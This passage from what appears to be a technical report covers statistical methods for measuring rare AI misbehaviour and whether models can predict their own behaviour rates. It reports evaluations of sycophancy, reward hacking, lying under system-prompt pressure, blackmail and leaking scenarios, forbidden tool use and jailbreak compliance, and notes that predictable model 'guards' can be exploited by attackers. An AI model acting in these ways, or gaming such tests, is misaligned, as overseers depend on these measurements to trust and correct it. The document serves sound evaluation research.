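Random error in the measured rates also limits the correlation between rates and reports. Even a model that states every true rate exactly won't correlate perfectly with noisy measurements. The highest correlation it could reach is the *noise ceiling*:

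$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true rates}}{\text{variance of true rates} + \text{noise variance}}$$

Suppose a tester measures many subjects whose true rates are evenly divided among 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. The variance of the true rates is 0.02, and the noise variance is 0.19 divided by the number of runs.

| Runs per subject | Reliability | Noise ceiling |
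|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.5 is close to the best possible result with 5 runs per subject, but only about half of it with 100.

Nobody knows the true rates in a real test, so Blandfort and Pawar treat the measured rates as true and simulate 300 pairs of repeat experiments. They estimate reliability as the average correlation within the pairs. They discard a model-test combination if its reliability is below 0.5, if every condition has the same rate, or if fewer than three conditions are usable. These criteria depend only on behaviour, so they can't favour one prediction method over another.

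It removed 15 of 108 combinations. In nine of them, the model never misbehaved. In the other six, the rates varied, but the noise was too large. Five of those six came from a discrimination test that scores the difference between two rates, each measured on 50 samples, so random errors in both rates affect the score.

This way of estimating reliability can overestimate it, because noise makes the measured rates more spread out than the true ones. If every subject had the same true rate, the measured rates would still differ by chance, and simulated repeats with as many runs as the original would correlate at about 0.5, which is the cut-off. Subtracting the expected noise variance from the variance of the measured rates gives a better estimate of the true spread.

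Discarding the nine combinations without misbehaviour makes sense for correlation, which needs some variation, but a tester can still compare the predicted and measured rates in those combinations. On PropensityBench, the test of forbidden tool use, every model answered 0%, and for GPT-5.5 this matched the measured rate in all ten conditions. Blandfort and Pawar also leave such cases out of their error and bias figures, so those figures somewhat understate how accurate the models' answers of 0% were.

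### Behaviours too rare to see

A measured rate of zero doesn't mean that the model never misbehaves. GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in Anthropic's scenarios of blackmail, leaking and letting a person die, which Blandfort and Pawar ran 20 times in each of 24 conditions. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

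$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Pooling all 480 runs gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on GPT-5.5's average rate in these scenarios, but the bound for a single condition, with 20 runs, is about 14%.

Suppose a model leaks a customer's private data in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations will find no leaks about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), but a million conversations would produce about 100. After a test with no leaks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 leaks per million conversations, so the test can't show whether 0%, 0.01% or 0.2% was the best estimate.

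If one run in 10,000 produces a leak, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Measuring the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100 leaks, or about a million runs.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces the behaviour, even if that probability is far too small to show up in one run. They then look at how the largest probability grows as they test more prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts shows roughly how risky the worst prompt in 100 and the worst in 1,000 are, and the trend suggests how risky the worst in 100,000 will be.

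Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. The method first converts each prompt's probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts that under fairly general conditions the share of prompts scoring above *ψ*, written *S*(*ψ*), follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once *ψ* is large:

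$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here *a* is negative. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the forecast:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The published formula has −*b* in place of +*b*, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The result is that −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example the factor is 0.75:

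| Prompts | −ln *Q*(*n*) | Probability for the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.012% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% | Forecast |

The same curve gives the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It also helps forecast the chance of at least one occurrence when each prompt runs once, which is 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*). That chance can be high even if each prompt's probability is low. With 100,000 prompts at 0.01% each, it is above 99.99%.

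In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated from token probabilities how likely several Claude models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests.

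The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But many of the probabilities were negligible, so the average absolute error stayed below two percentage points. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

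Measuring the probability of one harmful sentence misses replies that give the same instructions in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled at least 100 replies per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. Forecasts based on these counts missed the highest per-request probability of such a reply by 17 percentage points on average, and in 75% of cases correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%. The counts can include harmless replies, such as a refusal that warns against mixing bleach with vinegar.

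A forecast that depends on ten prompts can change a lot if the test prompts change. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, although attackers adapt their prompts to a model's replies. The tests extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular model receives billions of requests.

### Later methods for rare behaviour

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to forecast the highest risk in the rest, and found the forecasts reliable. This was an easier test, because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the sample. The full set also consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 original requests, so versions of the same request may have been in both parts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes agents so that a forecast from a few tasks better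 matches their worst results on a larger set. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) focuses on precise estimates for individual events, which could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. For long replies, the method finds the length that a fixed share of replies exceed, say 10%. It then generates new prompts whose replies also exceed that length, and repeats the process with those prompts. Four such steps reach an event with a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, its prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that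 the results don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes past conversations with users, removes identifying details, has a new model write the next reply and counts the undesired replies. The paper reports that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time among categories whose rate in real use changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Eshra and colleagues point out that the simulation can't resolve very rare behaviour.

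These methods can measure how often a behaviour occurs even when it would almost never appear in ordinary runs. The measured rate can then be compared with the model's own estimate, which has to be elicited separately.

### One answer or many

The way a tester combines repeated answers can change what kind of report they seem to be. Suppose a tester asks three models about a behaviour with a rate of 30%, many times at temperature 1 and once at temperature 0:

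| Replies at temperature 1 | Reply at temperature 0 | Average | Commonest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "30" | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| "0" in 70% of askings, "100" in 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| "0" in 40% of askings, "20", "30" and "40" in 20% each | 0% | 18% | 0% |

The second model gives single-draw reports. Each reply is wrong by 30 or 70 points, but the average is exactly right. If the tester keeps the most common reply instead of averaging, as people often do when combining answers to exam questions, the result is a mode-type report. If the tester asks 20 times, "0" will be the majority reply about 95% of the time.

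Averaging single-draw reports has the same sampling error as running the behaviour the same number of times. At a rate of 30%, twenty reports give a standard error of 10 points, so the tester's only saving is that a short question takes less compute than a full run. A model that always answers "30" needs to be asked only once.

The average also depends on temperature. If the second model answers at temperature 0.7, and a single token decides between "0" and "100", it will say "100" about 23% of the time, so the temperature alone will make its average 7 points too low.

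*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting models to estimate how people answer surveys: asking for the whole distribution three times and averaging the results, asking for a single answer five times at temperature 0.7, and asking for a single answer once with each of five paraphrases. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, the stated distributions scored 80 on average and the other two methods 64. After a statistical correction learned from real survey results, all three scored about 85.

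Asking directly for the distribution worked best without correction, but five sampled answers can only give percentages in steps of 20, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 exaggerates the most common answer. The comparison covered human opinions, so it doesn't show which method would work best for a model's own behaviour.

### Reading the token probabilities

For a yes/no question, a tester can sometimes make one call and read the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its first token, instead of sampling hundreds of answers at temperature 1. If "yes" has 24%, "no" has 56% and other tokens have 20%, the share of "yes" among valid answers is 24/80, or 30%.

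If the model writes its estimate as a percentage, the tester would multiply each possible number by the probability that the model writes it, then add the results. Some numbers may take several tokens, so the probability of "1" as the first token can include the probabilities of 1, 10 and 100.

Some services don't provide token probabilities. Token probabilities are also harder to use with a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of "yes" then depends on the reasoning the model wrote in that run. Blandfort and Pawar therefore measured yes/no decisions by sampling.

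### Paraphrases, option order and refusals

Repeating one question shows how much the answers vary at random, but not how much they depend on the wording. Asking five paraphrases ten times each shows both, and takes no more queries than asking one paraphrase 50 times. If the answers differ between paraphrases by more than their random errors, more repetitions of one wording won't help. In Blandfort and Pawar, repeated predictions were consistent, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, so random variation can't explain why the predictions matched behaviour only weakly.

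When a question asks which of two situations is riskier, the model may favour whichever comes first. Suppose the model picks one situation 90% of the time when it is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. Asking equally often in both orders averages out to 65%. Blandfort and Pawar swap the order in half of such questions.

The tester should decide in advance how to treat refusals. If a model is asked for an estimate 20 times, refuses 10 times and averages 30% in the rest, leaving out the refusals gives a mean of 30% and counting them as zeros gives 15%. Neither is clearly right, because a refusal isn't an estimate. The tester should report the share of refusals separately, especially if the model refuses most often when asked about the behaviours it shows most.

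### Keeping the settings the same

A model can describe its behaviour correctly and still score badly if the tester measures that behaviour under different settings. For example, a model may correctly state that it makes a certain single-token choice 30% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the rate falls to about 16%, so if the tester samples the behaviour at that temperature, the model will seem to overstate the rate by about 14 points.

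Sampling at low temperature also makes behaviour look steadier than users will find it. In *The Instability of Safety*, a single run agreed with the result of several runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

Changing the sampling temperature can reverse which of two conditions is riskier. Suppose that at temperature 1 every item in condition X produces the behaviour 40% of the time, while in condition Y 35% of the items always produce it and the rest never do. X is then riskier, at 40% to Y's 35%. At temperature 0.5, X falls to about 31% and Y stays at 35%, so a model that ranked the two correctly for temperature 1 would have the order wrong for 0.5.

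Reasoning settings also affect both reports and behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 refuses one of Blandfort and Pawar's questions about misuse when reasoning is off but answers it when reasoning is on. Reasoning changes how models behave in the tests as well, so Blandfort and Pawar treat each setting as a separate model. If a tester collects reports with reasoning on and behaviour with it off, any gap between them may come from the difference in settings.

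If each report is a single draw of "0" or "100", reports need to be sampled at the same temperature as the behaviour, because their average is right only if the model picks "100" as often as it abandons its answers and "0" as often as it keeps them. The temperatures can differ if the model reports a steady average instead.

### A protocol

The following plan suits behaviours that appear in a short conversation. Long agent tasks cost far more per run, and invented scenarios are a poor substitute for them in most tests.

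1. Fix the model version, provider, system prompt, reasoning setting and temperature, and use them for both behaviour and reports. Temperature 1 is a sensible choice unless the product uses another. Write down exactly what counts as the behaviour.
2. Try about 60 candidate behaviours with 20 runs each. Keep 24, half harmful and half neutral, with rates near 30% and near 70% in both groups, to tell the kinds of report apart.
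3. Discard the trial runs and measure again, because some behaviours will have passed the selection by luck. For each behaviour, run 20 items 10 times each, or 4,800 runs in all. For those exact items, the standard error is at most 3.5 points.
4. Grade the replies with a different model. Read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged replies by hand, chosen at random, and correct the rates if the grader makes mistakes.
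5. Ask about each behaviour in a new conversation, with the words "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you". Use five paraphrases and ask each 10 times, which takes 1,200 short calls. Ask each paraphrase once more at temperature 0 if the provider allows it.
6. Save every reply. For each behaviour, calculate the average, the commonest reply and the share of refusals.
7. Compare the averages with the measured rates, using absolute error, signed bias and correlation. Even perfect answers would miss the measured rates by about 2.6 points on average, because of sampling error. To get a 95% range for each score, draw 24 behaviours at random with repetition, recalculate the score, and do this 1,000 times.
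8. Calculate the noise ceiling, and leave behaviours without measurable variation out of the correlation only. Keep them in the error and bias figures.
9. If a behaviour never appears in 200 runs, record its rate as "below 1.5%" instead of 0%, and ask the model about 10,000 situations instead of 100. If the behaviour would be serious, continue to 3,000 runs, which lowers the bound to 0.1% if none of them shows it.

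## Experiments on predicting a single answer

If a model is asked repeatedly to predict a single reply, and its predictions vary in the same proportions as its actual replies, then it has some information about how often it gives each reply, even if it never writes a percentage.

### Predicting a reply before giving it

Binder and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In one prompt, they listed France, Japan and Portugal and asked for the next country. In a hypothetical question, they quoted that prompt and asked the model what the second character of its response would be. A model that replies "Somalia" to the prompt should predict "o". The model had to answer immediately, so it couldn't write out the country first and read off the letter.

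Other questions ask what the first word of the reply would be, or whether that word would start with a vowel. For multiple-choice prompts, the model predicts whether its answer would be among certain options, or whether it would pick the option that fits a description such as "wealth-seeking".

Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on roughly 30,000 hypothetical questions about its own behaviour, paired with the correct answers. The training used six kinds of prompt, including lists of countries and unfinished Wikipedia sentences. The test used six others, including lists of animals and exam questions, but asked about the same properties. GPT-4o's accuracy on the test prompts rose to 49.4%.

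Some of that gain may come from fewer refusals. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, often explaining that a language model can't predict what it would have said. Each refusal counted as a wrong prediction, so the 32.6% reflects both GPT-4o's ability to predict and how often it answered.

### Comparing the model with an observer

Any capable model could learn from thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour what Llama tends to say. Binder and colleagues therefore tested whether Llama could predict its own replies better than an observer given the same examples. They gave the examples to both Llama and GPT-4o and had each model predict Llama's replies. They also did the reverse, with Llama as the observer of GPT-4o.

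| Model whose replies are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain them either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than its observers did.

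Binder and colleagues call this introspection, which they define as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from one's training data. Under the strict definition, the observer should be a stronger model with all of Llama's training data. The researchers instead gave GPT-4o examples of Llama's behaviour, which they assume are roughly as informative.

### Changing the behaviour afterwards

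A model might have stored facts about its habits during the prediction training and only be repeating them. If so, its predictions should still describe its old habits after those habits change. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 ordinary replies from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how GPT-4o replied to other prompts. The new training contained no hypothetical questions, so it gave GPT-4o no examples of correct predictions about its changed behaviour.

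On prompts where the behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had therefore mostly adjusted without any instruction, although the old behaviour may still have influenced some of them. The results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

The models also began to lose their ability to predict themselves when the researchers trained them on more than 1,000 of Claude's replies. A developer who trains a model to predict itself and later updates it for other reasons would therefore need to retest its predictions.

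### Predictions in the right proportions

These accuracy figures are all for replies at temperature 0. To measure calibration, Binder and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and sampled the replies and the predictions 20 times each at temperature 1. In their illustration, a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" in 70% of replies, so a well-calibrated model asked to predict that letter should answer "a" 70% of the time.

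To score this, they group possible answers by how often they occur in the replies. For each group, they take the difference between the average frequency in the replies and the average frequency in the predictions, ignoring its sign. The mean absolute deviation is the average of these differences, so lower is better. For second letters in the animal prompts, the results for Llama 70B were:

| Training | Mean absolute deviation |
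|---|---|
| None | 23.0 |
| To predict its own behaviour | 8.7 |
| To predict another model's behaviour (cross-trained model) | 21.3 |

The figure of 8.7 describes a set of sampled predictions, each a single letter. The researchers calculated the percentages by counting these letters, and Llama didn't state any probabilities itself. Good calibration in such single-draw reports doesn't show that Llama would write "70" if asked how many of 100 replies would have "a" as their second letter.

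The result is still surprising because the training used only temperature-0 answers, which showed Llama the most likely letter for each prompt but not how often it would appear. A model that had learned only to predict the most likely letter would answer "a" every time in the animal example. Llama's predictions instead followed the frequencies of the three most common letters. Binder and colleagues suggest that Llama may simulate its whole distribution of replies.

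A simpler explanation could account for part of the match. A model that isn't sure which letter it is most likely to give will also spread its predictions, and it will be least sure when two letters are nearly tied. Its predictions would then vary more on the prompts where its replies vary more, even if it had no estimate of how often it gives each letter. The cross-trained model's poor score suggests that prediction training alone doesn't produce the match, but that model was also worse at predicting the most likely answer, so the two explanations remain hard to separate.

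GPT-4o's calibration improved for all four properties examined. Llama's improved clearly for the first word and the second character, but not for the ethical choices or the multiple-choice options. The ethical choices are the closest of the four to the behaviours a safety tester would want to ask about.

### Where self-prediction failed

Most models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they predicted the name of the main character in a story they would write, whether their film review would be positive, or how long their reply would be.

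Binder and colleagues think the length of the reply is the problem. They propose that a model predicts itself by *self-simulation*, in which it internally works out the start of its reply while processing the hypothetical question, then extracts the requested property. Finding the second letter of a country's name takes two short steps. A 500-word story is much harder to simulate this way because each word depends on the words before it.

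In the test closest to this report's opening example, Llama had to predict whether it would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" After training, it was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common outcome. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama could therefore learn to predict when it would change its answer, but it had no advantage over another model trained on the same records. A tester who already has such records could train another model on them instead of relying on Llama's predictions about itself.

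The training also transferred poorly to other kinds of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o improved from 26% to 41% on a task about predicting its own tokens, but it did not improve consistently on the other tasks. It also did not become clearly better at coordinating with copies of itself.

### Whether a reworded question is introspection

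A sceptic could object that the hypothetical question is just the original prompt with extra words around it. When asked "What would you say if someone asked you for the next country?", a model can ignore the first half, name a country and be right without using any knowledge of itself.

Binder and colleagues agree that a model asked to predict its whole reply could ignore the hypothetical framing and just answer the original prompt. They therefore ask for a property of the reply, such as its second letter. If the reply would be "Somalia", the correct answer is "o", so a model that ignores the framing and answers "Somalia" will get the question wrong.

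The sceptic can reply that the model may still answer the original prompt internally and then pick out the letter. This is self-simulation, and Binder and colleagues count it as introspection because their definition concerns who has access to a fact, not how they get it. The remaining disagreement is largely about what the word "introspection" means. For estimating rates, the practical limits of self-simulation matter more than the definition. Even if self-simulation works perfectly for one short reply, estimating a rate over hundreds of different conversations would require either many simulations or some other source of knowledge.

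### Self-knowledge and general knowledge

A model may not need self-knowledge to predict its own answer if almost every model would give the same one. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) try to separate self-knowledge from knowledge of how models generally answer. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, uses open-ended prompts without a standard answer and compares each model's predictions about itself with other models' predictions about that model.

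The π in the title stands for the model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it produces each possible continuation *a* of a text *s*. If *g* is some property of the continuation, the quantity that the model should be able to work out is

$$f(\pi, s) = E_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\,g(s,a)\,\right]$$

If *g* is 1 when a behaviour appears and 0 when it doesn't, this average is the behaviour rate, so the definition requires a mean-type report. But one of the main tasks is less demanding, because the model only has to predict a particular word, such as the second, of a reply at temperature 0. A model that knows only its most likely reply can get full marks.

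Across the benchmark, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues didn't train any model to make predictions, so the advantage doesn't depend on the special training that Binder and colleagues used. However, the other models had no examples of the target's behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a model can predict its own replies better than a predictor that has studied such examples.

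Naphade and colleagues generated 750 ethical dilemmas with two options and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. Each model tested reasoned through a dilemma in writing and stated the probability that it would choose each option. In separate conversations, it had to predict those probabilities without reasoning. For comparison, it also gave its immediate view of the dilemma without reasoning.

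GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its final probabilities than its immediate views were, so it could apparently anticipate some of the effect of reasoning on its opinion. But the final probabilities were also only the model's stated estimates. The researchers did not count how often GPT-5.2 chose each option, so it could have predicted its final probabilities accurately even if both sets of numbers were far from how often it would choose each option.

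Naphade and colleagues also found some evidence that a model asked about its reply draws on the reply it would give. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to respond to 500 prompts with arbitrary words from a list of 50. The training included no questions about the model, but afterwards it was better at naming the word it had learned to give when asked what its first or second word would probably be. They restricted its answers to the 50 words, which made the test easier than an open question.

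### Favourite animals

A conversation can lead a model to misdescribe its own habits. For *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal ten times each, always in a new chat. The models answered "octopus" in 37 of the 40 chats.

He then tried asking for the second-favourite animal first. The models tended to name the octopus again, and when he then asked for their favourite, they chose corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens. They also denied that they would have chosen the octopus if he had asked for the favourite first, although the 40 earlier chats suggest that they almost certainly would have.

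The model may be denying that the octopus would normally come first because it has just put the octopus second and the two answers would look inconsistent. If so, it is not predicting what it would answer in a different conversation. Asking for each self-estimate in a new conversation reduces this problem.

Schwitzgebel's test is small, and it covers what the models would have said, not how often they would have said it. How often an answer appears also depends on the models and how people access them. *AI loves octopuses* describes a larger count, in which 22 models each answered the favourite-animal question 113 times through the companies' APIs. Octopus made up 37% of the answers, dolphin 24% and dog 12%.

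### Describing all the possible answers

A model could describe everything it might say and how likely each possibility is, instead of predicting one answer. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model asked about France's main city, which might be 75% sure that it is Paris but sometimes name Toulouse or Marseille. They developed a score, SelfReflect, to test whether a written summary matches the answers the model gives over many runs.

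The score works like a fill-in-the-blank exercise:

1. Sample 50 answers from the model.
2. Sample another 50 answers and hide one word at a time.
3. Have a second model, the judge, guess each hidden word after reading the summary.
4. Have the judge guess again after reading the first 50 answers instead of the summary.
5. Measure how far apart the two sets of guesses are, and average over words, answers and questions.

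If the summary mentions only Paris, the judge will put nearly all its probability on "Paris". After reading the 50 answers, it will leave some for Toulouse and Marseille. In symbols, with *s* for the summary, *A* for the 50 answers, *b* for the hidden word, *r* for the rest of the sentence and *W* for the distance between two distributions,

$$\text{score} = E\left[\,W\big(p(b \mid s, r),\; p(b \mid A, r)\big)\right]$$

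The judge also sees the question both times. With a perfect summary, the judge would make the same guesses as with the answers, and the summary would score zero.

In 94.2% of cases, SelfReflect gave a good summary a better score than one that left out some possibilities and details. It was somewhat less sensitive to probabilities: in 83.5% of cases, it gave a summary with percentages a better score than one that just joined the answers with "or". A summary can therefore score better by listing the answers more completely, even if its percentages are no more accurate.

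Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models on trivia questions. They compared summaries with the model's greedy (temperature-0) answer, which is effectively a mode-type report. The scores below, multiplied by 1,000, are for four of the models:

| Model | Greedy answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
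| Phi 4 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking a model to describe its possible answers didn't consistently beat giving the single greedy answer. Across the 20 models, the largest improvement was 2 points, while the worst result was 20 points worse than the greedy answer's. Four models trained to reason at length did no better.

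The greedy answer is a strong baseline because models often give the same answer every time. Qwen2.5 72B did so on about half of the questions, and for these a single answer is the best possible summary. When the model reasoned about alternatives, on 36% of questions its summary offered several possibilities even though its sampled answers contained only one.

The summaries improved when the researchers put sampled answers back into the model's context. With 20 samples, 19 of the 20 models scored 4 to 14 points better than their greedy answers, and the smallest model scored the same. So most of the models could describe a spread of answers when they were shown samples, but had difficulty working out the spread without them.

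Summarising samples gives a more accurate description than asking the model to introspect. It isn't self-knowledge, though, since another model could read the same 20 answers and describe them equally well. It also requires the repeated runs that asking the model directly is supposed to avoid.

### Acting at a requested rate

In the reverse task, the model is given a probability and must behave accordingly. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told models to output "1" with a certain probability and "0" otherwise, and ran each request 100 times in separate calls. If a model followed the instruction, a graph of the observed rate of "1" against the requested rate would be a diagonal line.

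All eight models almost always answered "0" when the requested probability of "1" was below 50% and "1" when it was above. At a requested 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of calls. Raising its temperature to the maximum made essentially no difference.

The step overrode the models' preferences between words. When the requested probability of "sun" was exactly 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" about 98% of the time. At 49%, it never chose "sun".

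Yang and Zhang also used a realistic problem from genetics. In it, a fragment of genetic material matches two genes equally well, and earlier fragments split 1,000 to 1,500 between gene A and gene B. To preserve those proportions, a model should assign the new fragment to gene A 40% of the time. All five models they tested worked out this strategy correctly but picked gene A in almost none of the runs.

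Asking for several decisions in one reply brought the average closer to the requested rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched that rate when it made ten choices in a row, apparently because later choices compensated for earlier ones. But the choices weren't independent. At a requested rate of 15%, ten independent draws contain exactly one "1" about 35% of the time, and most of the models produced exactly one far more often. A tester who asks a model to imagine ten conversations in one reply may therefore get a plausible average with too little variation.

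*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports strong biases even when every option should have been equally likely. Its experiments mostly show skewed choices rather than steps, since no option has the highest requested probability. In one test, a model guards four servers and must pick one to inspect, giving each an equal chance. An attacker who knows the guard's habits should succeed 75% of the time if the guard picks randomly, but would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against three Gemini models, because each model had a server it almost never inspected.

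Sufficiently large models could draw correctly from a requested distribution when Gu and colleagues supplied a random number between 0 and 1, so the problem lies in producing randomness rather than in using the probabilities. Post-training may make the bias worse. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on a single digit when asked to choose uniformly from 0 to 9. The version without post-training gave each digit between 5% and 14%.

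### What this means for stated probabilities

A model that can't deliberately produce a behaviour 30% of the time may still be able to report a 30% rate. Writing "30" requires no randomness, because the right answer is the same every time. The step-shaped curve also doesn't mean that ordinary behaviour jumps between 0% and 100%, since a model that gives in to users in 30% of conversations isn't aiming for that rate.

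The experiments also don't show that models predict their own behaviour badly, because no one asked the models for predictions. In the genetics problem, the model planned to pick gene A 40% of the time. If a tester had asked how often it would actually pick gene A, a model with good self-knowledge would have answered close to 0%, and one that merely repeated its plan would have answered 40%. Asking this would be a useful test of policy answers, since the behaviour is harmless and the plan is far from the actual rate.

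The results give testers a reason to avoid asking for a simulated outcome. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it gives in 30% of the time, and the tester asks it to imagine one conversation and say whether it gave in. If the model tries to turn its estimate into a random choice, it may answer "no" nearly every time. The average of many such answers would then be close to 0% instead of 30%. Asking for the probability directly avoids the need for a random choice.

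Llama's sampled letters in the Binder experiment did follow the right proportions, so single-draw reports can work. This may be because Llama had to answer immediately and wasn't given a rate to reproduce. It was also a 2024 model with special training, and a newer model that reasons before it answers could behave more like the models in *Failure to Mix*.

### Reading the prediction from inside the model

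A model may have information that it doesn't report. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (NeurIPS 2025) looks for such information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input and predicts what the model will do. The probe uses only the activations for the prompt, so it predicts the behavior before the model writes any tokens.

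The probes could predict a range of behaviours over the whole reply, including whether the model would fail to follow instructions or comply with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass its safety training. A statistical method called conformal prediction put limits on the probes' error. A warning system built on the probes cut successful jailbreaks by 91%. On text-classification tasks where the model normally reasons before answering, the probes could often predict its answer in advance, which reduced computation by 65% on average over 27 datasets with little loss of accuracy.

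By contrast, the models Binder and colleagues tested failed to predict properties of their longer replies when asked. At least some features of a long reply can be predicted from the activations before the model starts writing, so a wrong self-prediction may mean that the model didn't report information that was available to it. However, the two studies cover different behaviours and models, so they don't show that the information was available when Binder's models failed.

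A probe also has an advantage over a model answering a question, because it is trained on many examples labelled with what the model went on to do. Some of the probe's success may come from recognising risky prompts, which a classifier that reads only the text could also do. To measure how much a model fails to report, a tester would need to compare the probe, a text-only classifier and the model's own prediction on the same prompts.

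## Experiments on predicting how often a behaviour occurs

A model can't determine how often it does something over many conversations by simulating a single reply. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict these frequencies anyway. They measured nine kinds of behaviour, predicted the rates in fifteen ways, and compared each model's answers about itself with predictions that contained nothing specific to that model.

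The experiments used six small and mid-sized models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4-nano, and three larger ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each larger model counts as two entries, one with reasoning off and one with low-effort reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

| Evaluation | Behaviour | Conditions in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct exam answer when the user insists on another | 23 |
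| Capability | Answering an exam question correctly | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Picking an exam option it believes is wrong because it earns more points | 23 |
| DiscrimEval | Deciding loans, jobs and parole differently by age, sex or race | 33 |
| MASK | Asserting something it doesn't believe when the system prompt presses it to | 9 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 10 |
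| Airline, policy | Making a change to a booking that company policy forbids | 7 |
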